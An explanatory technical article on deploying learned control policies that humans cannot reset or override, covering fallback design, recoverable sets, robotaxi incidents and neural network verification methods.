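# Safe deployment of learned control policies that humans cannot reset or override

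## What changes when a learned policy cannot be reset or overridden

A learned control policy is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine. Engineers create this mapping through training instead of writing it by hand. Such policies now fly racing drones, turn satellites, move robot arms and hold plasma in place in experimental fusion reactors.

Nearly all learned control policies depend on people to provide resets and overrides. A reset returns the machine and its surroundings to a known starting state so that the machine can try the task again. In an override, a person takes over, corrects or stops the machine in time to change the outcome. On some machines, neither is available when it is needed. The policy then has one attempt, without help, sometimes in conditions that its training never included. People have to do beforehand, or build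 into the machine, whatever they would otherwise have done during the run.

### The control loop and how training fills it

The state sₜ of a machine and its surroundings consists of the positions, speeds, temperatures and other quantities that affect what happens next. Sensors turn part of that state into an observation oₜ, which is usually noisy. The policy π uses the observation to pick a command, aₜ = π(oₜ). The command and the physics together produce the next state, and the loop repeats. The next state is drawn from a probability distribution, sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ), because the same command in the same state can have different results.

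A fusion reactor gives an unusually simple example. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine a hot plasma in a doughnut-shaped vessel. Stretching the plasma vertically improves the confinement but makes it unstable, so any drift up or down grows exponentially unless a coil pushes the plasma back. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a Chinese tokamak. The policy's basic observation is one number, the plasma's height relative to the midplane. Every 0.1 milliseconds, it sets a coil voltage between −180 and 180 volts.

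The policy was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward. The reward at each step was |Zₜ₋₁| − |Zₜ|, where Z is the plasma's height, so it was positive if the plasma moved towards the midplane. Training adjusts the network to raise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ], the expected total reward over a trial, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training ran in a simulator for 100,000 steps. Each trial ended after 500 steps, or sooner if the plasma strayed 5 centimetres, and then another began, so the policy had at least 200 attempts. The reactor cannot be restarted in this way, and an uncontrolled vertical displacement there can put severe electromagnetic loads on the vessel and threaten its structure.

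In imitation learning, the other common method, human operators demonstrate a task many times, and the network learns to reproduce their commands from the same camera images and sensor readings. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes how robots have learned to fold clothes and make coffee this way, and how the method fails. A small error takes the robot to a state that the demonstrators seldom or never visited. Its next command is then less accurate than the last, and the errors compound.

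### What a reset supplies

Resets allow repeated attempts, each from a good starting point. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) models them in training as a probability ε, at every step, that the next state comes from the distribution of starting states, ρ, instead of from the physics, P: P̂ = (1 − ε)P + ερ. In a simulator, ε can be freely made as large as anyone likes, but on real hardware each reset usually requires a person. For a machine that nobody can reset, ε = 0.

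In one experiment, two large pre-trained robot policies, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, were fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on 16 simulated pick-and-place tasks, with the scene reset every 80, 320 or 2,560 steps. As resets became less frequent, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 65% to 37% to 0%, and SpatialVLA's from 65% to 25% to 2%. Without a reset, each task started with the objects where the previous one had left them. Objects drifted across the table until some lay beyond the arm's reach, and from then on no command could earn a reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

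These are failures of training with few resets, not of a finished policy in its only run. However, policies that Wu and colleagues trained with a reset every 320 steps did better with unfamiliar object layouts than policies trained with a reset every 80 steps, so some exposure to disorder seems to help, provided that training does not collapse first.

Many machines cannot be used to train a policy by trial and error. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) judged this impractical at DIII-D, an American tokamak, because of safety and cost. They built a model of the plasma from about 16,000 past experiments, most of them four to five seconds long, and trained the policy inside the model. The model can be reset any number of times, but it only approximates the plasma, so the policy can behave differently on the real machine.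 Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap.

Policies can still depend on resets after training, sometimes without anyone noticing. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a small robot arm with two imitation-trained policies, one that puts a cube in a tray and one that takes it out again. The first policy worked when run on its own but failed five times out of five in a continuous loop, because each attempt began where the last had ended, while every demonstration had begun from the same home pose. Returning the arm to that pose between attempts fixed the problem.

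In later sessions with the same arm, the tray-filling policy succeeded in 28 of 47 attempts, about 60%. Right after a failure, it succeeded in 8 of 13, which is much the same rate. If the tries are independent (13 is a small number to judge by), three of them give about a 93% chance of at least one success, compared with 60% for a machine that gets only one try.

Researchers have found ways to reset a task without a person. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) lists several, including policies that learn to undo the task and sets of tasks that undo one another. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents write the reset routine. One such routine has the machine grip a graphics card, pull it out of its motherboard slot and position it for the next attempt. These automated resets work only where the machine can undo what it did.

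### What an override supplies

A policy that handles ordinary cases can be useful long before it handles every case, as long as someone can override it to correct its rare errors. Developers cannot simply list the remaining cases in advance. Agia notes that today's most capable manipulation policies remain sensitive to lighting, the shape and position of objects, and the phrasing of instructions, and that some of the resulting failures may be impossible to anticipate.

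A human override must reach the machine in time to change the outcome. Let d be the one-way signal delay between machine and operator, r the time the operator needs to notice, decide and act, and T the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the point after which nothing can change the outcome. Roughly, an override works only if 2d + r < T. It fails if d is too long, T is too short, the link is lost, or nobody is there to respond, in which case r has no limit.

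Mars is the standard case of signal delay. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, by McBrayer, Chai and Judd, puts the maximum one-way delay at about 22 minutes. NASA's *Space Communications* gives a range of 4 to 24 minutes, although the distances it quotes, 35 and 250 million miles, correspond to about 3 and 22 minutes at the speed of light. When the Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, the descent took about seven minutes and a radio signal needed more than 11 to reach Earth. By the time the team heard that the spacecraft had entered the atmosphere, the rover was already on the ground, according to NASA JPL's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile*. Perseverance used conventional software to land, but a learned policy would have faced the same delay.

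Tokamak operators are close by, but events happen too fast for them to intervene. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) delayed the start of its autonomous drones by 50 to 250 milliseconds to match typical human reaction times. The controller on the EXL-50U tokamak runs 2,500 control steps in 250 milliseconds. In one discharge that Xing and colleagues report, the learned policy ran for a total of 200 milliseconds, which is shorter than a slow human reaction. Disruptions are also common on this machine. They ended 95 of 251 earlier discharges, and vertical displacement caused 77% of those disruptions.

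A link can also drop out by accident or because somebody jams it. In May 2025, during the APIARY test of a learned policy on Astrobee, a robot that flies inside the International Space Station, an operator started a docking manoeuvre and the robot completed it during a loss of signal (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025). Some losses are predictable years ahead, so operators can prepare for them in a way they cannot for a sudden dropout. About every 26 months, the Sun passes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact for two to three weeks, by the estimate of McBrayer and colleagues. Operators of robotic missions put their machines into a planned safe mode beforehand.

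The last and most ordinary reason is that nobody is in a position to act. In the first unattended session of the arm that Telrandhe and Sharma built, the policy for taking the cube out of the tray twice stopped one or two centimetres above it. The scheduling program detected a cube in the tray and selected the same move again, with each attempt taking 48 seconds. None of its rules would have made it stop. The events were slow and the delay was negligible, and a person watching the table could easily have fixed the problem by hand. The failure wasted some time and caused a little wear on the motors. On a heavier machine, the same gap in supervision could do much more damage.

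Operators often lose only some of their ability to intervene, so it helps to ask separately what they can do before, during and after a run. InnoCube, a German nanosatellite, carried a learned controller that operators could at first command live only while the satellite passed over a ground station, for about 12 minutes at most. Later they uploaded command lists for unsupervised experiments of up to 15 minutes. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators could set the safety limits in advance, and if the satellite broke one and shut the controller off, they could reset it afterwards for another experiment. Nobody could steer during the unsupervised run. A safety argument that depends on human intervention during a run should therefore not rely on operators' ability to set limits beforehand or reset afterwards.

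### One run, and errors that stay

The E in the training objective above stands for an average over many possible trials, but a machine launched once gets only one trial. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gave the name single-life reinforcement learning to the problem of completing a task in one trial without help. Its objective has no expectation and is the sum of rewards in the one trial that happens. An average can also hide rare failures. A policy that does very well 99 times and destroys the machine once may score higher than a timid policy that never destroys it, depending on how heavily the designers penalized destruction.

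A drone's success rate is good evidence about how it will do over a season of flights, but it is evidence about the next flight only so far as that flight resembles the ones counted. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in 2025. The team's most reliable network completed 38 of its 43 flights (88.4%), and most of the mishaps came from hardware or development work. For the later heats the team flew a faster, more aggressive network, which finished the semi-final in 16.59 seconds. In the final, the organisers' results show no finishing time for the drone or its human opponent. A racing team can accept that because there will be another race.

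How serious a failed run is depends on whether the error is reversible, meaning the machine can return to a good state on its own. A robot arm that misses a cube can try again, but if it knocks the cube out of reach, it is stuck, even though a person could put the cube back in a second. Removing the human therefore makes some errors permanent that used to be trivial. Simulations by Wu and colleagues give some idea of the size of this effect. Adding a script that reset the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or out of reach, on top of the rare scheduled resets, raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14% to 64%.

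Much research on learning without resets does not address mistakes from which the machine cannot recover. Chen and colleagues, for instance, assume that it can recover from any mistake. This assumption is reasonable for studying how to adapt, but it does not hold for a lander or a tokamak.

### Unfamiliar conditions

The human also handled situations that nobody had planned for. Conditions are unfamiliar when the dynamics, surroundings or sensor behaviour differ from those in the training data, which the technical literature calls distribution shift.

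When the dynamics change, the same command has a different effect. When InnoCube's operators switched on its reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn the satellite, a wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds, a delay that the simulator had not included. The surroundings can also change, and Wu and colleagues point out that even a small change in lighting can make a robot policy fail. A faulty sensor can give wrong readings even if the world is the same as it was in training. The accelerometers on the racing drone regularly hit the top of their range in hard turns, so the true acceleration was higher than they could measure.

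Engineers can design for conditions like these once they know about them, and the satellite and the drone both handled them. Policies also create unfamiliar conditions themselves, when their errors compound or when they resume from where they stopped, as with the arm that had not returned to its home position.

### The order of the work

Engineers first design the fallback, which is what the machine does when the learned policy can no longer be trusted. Every later safeguard needs a fallback to switch to, and a machine without an override cannot rely on stopping and calling a person. Engineers then prove the properties that mathematics can settle before the run, and test what the proofs leave open. Since proofs and tests will not cover every condition, engineers also limit the policy's commands while it runs and add monitors for unfamiliar conditions and approaching failure. They decide whether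 the policy may adapt during its run only after these safeguards are in place, because a policy that changes itself is no longer quite the one they proved properties of and tested. Finally, someone has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to deploy the machine.

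## Choosing a fallback that is safe without help

The fallback of a machine that nobody can reach has to end in a safe state, one the machine can stay in without harm until a better option is available. Stopping is often safe, but a drone that switches off in mid-air will fall, and a car that stops on a railway crossing may be hit by a train. Engineers therefore have to work out the safe state separately for each machine and each phase of its task.

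### The envelope, the failures and the phases

Designers start by writing down the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which they intend the machine to work. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, use the car industry's term, operational design domain, and apply it to any robot. The envelope may cover terrain, weather, time of day and the behaviour of people and vehicles nearby. In their view, a safety guarantee only rules out certain disasters under those conditions. A limit such as "wind below 10 m/s" is much more useful than "calm weather" because an instrument can check it during the run, when nobody will be there to judge what counts as calm.

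The next step is failure mode and effects analysis, a routine method in aerospace and car making. Engineers list each way each part can fail, what that does to the machine, how the machine could detect it and what it should then do. For example, a camera can go black, which software can easily detect, or freeze on its last image. A frozen image of an empty road looks normal, though, and a policy that relies on it may speed up.

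If nobody can override the machine, "operator takes over" cannot serve as a fallback, so any entry in the failure analysis that relies on it needs a different one. Engineers also have to look for single events that disable both the policy and its fallback, such as a camera freezing when both steer by it. The learned policy needs separate entries because it can give a bad command in an unfamiliar scene even when every part of the machine works as designed.

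Engineers then ask which state is safe without human help in each phase of the task, and for how long. Suppose a drone carries medicine across a lake 6 kilometres wide at 10 m/s, which takes 10 minutes. Its battery lasts 14 minutes, and hovering drains it as fast as flying.

| Phase | Safe course without help | How long the drone can wait first |
|---|---|---|
| On the launch pad | Keep the motors off | Indefinitely |
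| First half of the crossing | Hover, then turn back and land | 14 minutes at the shore, falling to 4 at the midpoint |
| Second half of the crossing | Hover, then fly on and land | 4 minutes |
| Last metres of the landing | Finish the landing | No time |

Four minutes may be long enough to let a gust pass or restart a navigation computer, but it is too short to wait for a boat. To allow a longer wait, the designers would have to fit a bigger battery or choose a narrower part of the lake before the flight.

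### What each fallback needs

On the launch pad, the drone has a passive fallback because it can switch off and stay where it is. A satellite that stops steering and drifts has one too. Passive fallbacks need no working sensors or actuators and little or no power, so they are the most dependable choice where they exist. Designers can sometimes create one. For example, many robot arms have spring-loaded brakes that electricity holds open, so the arm locks in place instead of dropping when the power fails.

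A passive fallback is possible only if the machine stays harmless when left alone. In a tokamak with a vertically stretched plasma, switching off the control coil would let the plasma drift into the vessel wall. Other machines can be left alone safely, but only for a limited time. For example, a tumbling satellite can no longer keep its solar panels pointed at the Sun, so it may run out of power.

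Hovering, holding a position and braking are active fallbacks, which work only as long as the equipment behind them does. A hovering drone needs power, enough working rotors, gyroscopes to keep it level and a way to measure its position so that it can correct for wind. A car braking in a straight line needs less sensing, but it still needs working brakes and a road with enough grip. The loss of any of these belongs on the list of failure modes. For instance, a drone that hovers when it loses satellite navigation must have another way to measure its position.

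During a landing, there may be no safe state to fall back to. Once the Perseverance rover had entered the Martian atmosphere, it could not stop or turn back, so the only safe course was to finish landing. A backup controller can still take over, but it has to be able to land the machine itself. Engineers can prepare by equipping the machine with spare fuel and duplicate sensors and by checking everything they can before the landing begins.

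### The recoverable set

A fallback works only from some states. Hsu and colleagues call the states that a machine must never enter, such as a collision, the failure set F. A machine outside F may already be unable to stay out of it. Their example is a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

The machine's next state is sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, dₜ), where dₜ is a disturbance, such as wind or worn brakes, from the set D that the designers allow for. A backup controller π_b carries out the fallback. The recoverable set R contains every state from which π_b keeps the machine out of F at all later times, whatever disturbances from D occur. The machine must switch to the fallback while its state is still in R.

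Engineers cannot check infinitely many future steps one by one, so they look for an invariant set. A set Ω is invariant under a controller π if f(s, π(s), d) is in Ω for every s in Ω and every d in D. A machine that starts in Ω therefore stays there as long as the controller runs and the disturbances stay within D, and it is safe throughout if Ω has no state in common with F. Any such set for the backup controller lies inside R, so engineers can use it as a conservative approximation when they cannot calculate R exactly. R itself may leave out states from which a different fallback could keep the machine safe, for example by swerving where the backup controller only brakes.

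A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows how quickly a state can drop out of R. If the car travels at speed v, takes a time τ to start braking and then slows at a constant rate b, its stopping distance is

D_stop = vτ + v²/(2b).

At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 22.5 metres while braking, or 30 metres in all. If a slippery road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 45 metres and the total becomes 52.5 metres. A car 40 metres from the obstacle can stop with 10 metres to spare on the good road. On the slippery road it needs 12.5 metres more than it has, so it hits the obstacle at about 7.9 m/s even if the fallback starts at once.

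The car's position, speed and distance from the obstacle are the same in both cases. A fallback that relies only on those three numbers will treat the state as recoverable even on the slippery road, where it isn't. If slippery roads are part of the envelope, the designers have to keep the car at least 52.5 metres away at this speed, or give it a way to measure grip before it needs the brakes. They could also slow the car to just under 13 m/s, where 40 metres is enough even on the slippery road.

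The delay needs the same care because the learned policy may still control the car during it. If the policy accelerates the car at 2 m/s² for that half-second, stopping on the good road takes about 33 metres instead of 30.

Designers can require safety against every disturbance in the set D or accept a small probability of failure. Hsu and colleagues consider the second option reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional bump is acceptable. In driving, they warn, a probabilistic assessment can miss rare and extreme events even though they matter most. Planning for the worst case requires someone to decide how bad the worst case is. If the road is icier than anything in D, the guarantee no longer applies.

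### When a car moves after it has stopped

When nothing around a robot moves, the simplest safe set for avoiding collisions is the set of positions in which the robot stands still without touching anything. A stopped car is not always safe, because the traffic around it moves. Engineers of driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped condition that a fallback aims to reach. As Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the term means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. SAE J3016, the industry recommended practice that defines the term, states that safety is outside its scope.

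On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who then ended up in the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Koopman reconstructs what followed from reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. The pedestrian entered the taxi's lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking at that moment would have avoided the collision, so the state was still recoverable. The taxi sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

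The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. One-twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to reach its minimal risk condition by pulling over. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The collision detector had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises Exponent's finding that the car's system had incorrect locations for the woman, the point of impact on the car and the car itself. Without those errors, the car would have made an emergency stop. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, but the design could not handle the situation, so an analysis that listed only broken parts would have missed the problem.

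Remote staff could not have prevented the second movement, because the car was already pulling over when they connected to it, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move again, because it had recent evidence that it had probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her. A machine without a remote link cannot get permission, so after a collision it would have to stay put unless its sensors gave good evidence that moving was safe.

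A fairly crude check cut the dragging short. The woman's body held the car back and made a wheel slip, which triggered the check and put the car into a degraded mode that slowed it to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. The software never detected that someone was trapped. Without the check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

Cruise acknowledged in a recall statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International that its software could try to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise said one reason was that it had not told the DMV about the dragging when they met the next morning.

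### When a car waits for help

In the Cruise accident, the car moved when it should have stayed still. Two years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had the reverse problem in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go.

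This usually works well. The cars handled 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But from about 5 p.m. the requests far exceeded normal volume and replies took longer, so some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

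Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that it had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo cautions that this total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic and erratic drivers. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA.

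The number of stops alone does not measure the harm they did. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The agency says that it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut using its records, and that these records probably leave out many incidents.

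Waiting for confirmation is reasonable for one car when somebody answers within seconds. But it still relies on help, and the power cut led many cars to request it at once. When requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the queue keeps growing, and so does the response time r in the override condition 2d + r < T. An analysis of one car's failures would probably miss this, so a fleet needs its own analysis. The power cut also took down mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze at once in an earthquake, flood or fire.

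Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in help requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. A car that had lost its connection might never receive that marking, so it would need an onboard rule. For example, if no answer came within a set time, the car could follow the four-way-stop procedure to clear the intersection and then park.

A stopped car can also run out of power. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's incident register entry *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The mayor then called for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*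 (2026) reports.

California had already adopted some rules of this kind in April, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and when officials declare an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. A car can therefore no longer stop in such a zone and stay there, and it needs enough power and a working link to leave.

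### When a car carries on too far

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break to slow the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

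Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen earlier entries into closed freeway work zones. The DMV decided that the company's corrective actions had not worked, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. Its overall crash record is also good, but workers in a closed lane rely on every car staying out of it.

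A fallback might have helped here if something had triggered it in time. A car that recognises a closure well ahead can take an exit or stop on the shoulder. Once among the cones, it has fewer options, and stopping in a lane of fast traffic would be dangerous too. Before the DMV reopens the freeways to Waymo, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

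### Stopping early or continuing in a degraded mode

When something seems wrong, a machine can stop early or continue in a degraded mode, with a lower speed, fewer functions or a smaller operating envelope. Designers should make this choice in advance for each failure and each phase.

The case for stopping early is that the machine's state is still well inside the recoverable set, and its brakes and sensors probably still work. It can also stop without diagnosing the fault. Engineers can analyse a short stop more easily than a long drive with damaged equipment.

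Stopping early produces false alarms, and too many of them make a machine useless. Hsu and colleagues mention prototype driverless cars that gave up merging onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. That only makes a passenger late, but a machine with only one run may lose its whole mission to a false alarm unless it can check itself and resume without help.

A precautionary stop can also come too late or in the wrong place. Waymo tracked a storm in the Bay Area on 18 November 2026, reduced the number of its cars on the road and then paused service at around 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

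Continuing makes more sense where stopping is dangerous, as at a busy junction, or where the machine cannot stay stopped for long, as over a lake. A degraded mode can also widen the safety margin, as slowing from 15 to 13 m/s did for the car on the slippery road. Waymo applied the idea to a whole fleet after its June recall. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that 3,871 cars were to avoid highways until they received new software. Waymo's staff made that decision, but engineers can build similar limits into a machine beforehand, such as keeping a drone with a weak battery on routes over land.

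Continuing is risky because the machine has to rely on the parts or judgements that are in doubt. Suppose q is the probability of harm if the machine stays where it is, and c is the probability of harm on the way to a better place and after it arrives. If the possible harms are equally serious, moving is worthwhile only when c is less than q. The Cruise taxi's software acted as if c were small because it had misread the collision. After an impact or a sensor fault, c is usually harder to estimate than q, which is a good reason to stay put unless the engineers already know that stopping in that place is dangerous. If the machine does move, engineers can limit how far it goes and have it stop at any unexpected resistance.

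If a phase has no fallback, the system can only abort safely before the phase begins. A lander that can wait in orbit should therefore run its checks there, where a failed check would only cause a delay and perhaps use some fuel. Perseverance could not do this because it flew straight from interplanetary space into the Martian atmosphere.

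## Proving properties of the policy before deployment

A proof can cover every state in a region, including those nobody would think to test, while a test shows what a policy does from only one starting state. This makes proofs especially useful for a machine that gets only one run.

The simplest claim to prove is that the network's command stays within given limits for every observation in a given region. This claim, called an output bound, concerns only the network. An example is "the network brakes at half strength or more whenever an obstacle is less than 20 metres away". Limits that are the same for every observation need no proof, because a line of code can clip any command that exceeds them.

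A stronger claim is that the network and the machine together, started from any allowed state, never leave a safe set of states. Engineers call this a closed-loop property because each command affects the next observation. A bound on the network's outputs does not imply it, since a series of commands that each look sensible can still end in a crash.

### Bounding the output

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a nonlinear function. The most common one is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with two inputs and two such neurons:

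y = ReLU(2a − b) − ReLU(a + b), with a and b between 0 and 1.

Suppose that y is a steering command and the engineers have to show that it never exceeds 1.

Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a range. Since 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2. The sum a + b lies between 0 and 2, and so does the second ReLU's output. Subtracting the second range from the first puts y between −2 and 2. This bound is sound, meaning that no real output falls outside it, but it is too loose to prove the property. The true range is −1.5 to 1. For y to reach 2, the first ReLU would have to output 2, which requires a = 1, while the second output 0, which requires a = 0. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons receiving the same a.

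Linear relaxation keeps that connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines. The second neuron is easy, because a + b is never negative and ReLU(a + b) is simply a + b. The input of the first neuron, z = 2a − b, runs from −1 to 2 and so crosses zero, where the ReLU bends. Over this range the ReLU never rises above the line that joins its two endpoints, 2(z + 1)/3. Therefore

y ≤ 2(2a − b + 1)/3 − (a + b) = (a − 5b + 2)/3.

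The right-hand side is largest at a = 1 and b = 0, where it equals 1, which proves the property.

For the lower bound, ReLU(z) is at least λz for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 or 1 gives y ≥ −2, which is no better than the interval bound. With λ = ½, the terms in a cancel and leave y ≥ −1.5b, so y is at least −1.5. Modern verification programs search for good slopes automatically.

The relaxation happens to be exact for this network, but in general it leaves gaps. At z = 0, for instance, the upper line is at 2/3 while the ReLU is 0. In a deep network, these gaps accumulate across layers, and the final bound may be too loose to prove anything.

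Branch-and-bound removes the gaps by splitting the problem into cases. If 2a ≥ b, the first ReLU passes its input through, so y = (2a − b) − (a + b) = a − 2b, which is at most 1. If 2a < b, the first ReLU gives 0, so y = −(a + b), which is at most 0. Either way y is at most 1, and the proof needs no relaxation. When a case stays undecided in a larger network, the program splits on another neuron or cuts the input region in two, then recomputes the bounds. It continues until it has proved every case, found an input that breaks the property, or run out of time. If it runs out of time, the property remains unproved, and engineers should not treat the result as a near-success.

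A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take a very long time in the worst case. In practice, good bounds determine whether most neurons are active or inactive without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to fix all the others.

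### From days to seconds on an aircraft network

Their test case, ACAS Xu, became the standard one in the field. It advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original design looks up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

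Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. This took just under eight hours in total. Proving another property, about the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and the program timed out on the other four. For one network, it took 11 hours to find an input that led to advice ruled out by the property being checked.

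Nine years later, the same problems are routine. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for such programs, includes 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186, mostly within seconds. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Some of the gain comes from graphics processors, but splitting matters too. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses linear relaxation without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139.

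The competition has also grown, from eight teams in 2025 to eleven in 2026. The 2025 figure is from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier, but settled only 38 of 60 problems on much smaller classifiers that the organisers had selected partly because they were hard.

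A verifier can itself be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed program, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, had none. For a machine that gets only one run, the worst error is to report a property as proved when it does not hold, so it makes sense to run a second, independently written verifier on every property that the safety argument needs. The competition's organisers want every program to eventually output a proof that a separate checker can confirm.

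Many verifiers model the policy in exact real arithmetic, but the machine's processor rounds at every step, so an output proven to be just within the limit may exceed it in operation. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

### Following the policy and the machine together

The ACAS Xu proofs, though correct, concern single pieces of advice. They do not rule out collisions, which depend on how two aircraft move over many rounds of advice. In 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted that nobody had yet proved that the networks prevent collisions from every starting position. Bak and Tran (2022) then analysed the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* and found that the networks could fail to prevent a collision, even under assumptions that should make collisions easier to avoid: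 perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly and an intruder that only flies straight.

Closed-loop reachability follows a whole set of states instead of a single one. It starts with S₀, the set of all allowed starting states, and repeats the same steps for each control period:

1. Bound the policy's commands over the current set Sₖ, using the methods above. Call the resulting set of commands Aₖ.
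2. Use the model of the machine, f, to compute a set Sₖ₊₁ that contains every next state f(s, a, d), for all s in Sₖ, a in Aₖ and disturbances d in D.
3. Check that no state along the way, including between control updates, lies in the failure set F.

If none of the sets up to the last step overlaps F, the machine is safe through that step from every starting state in S₀.

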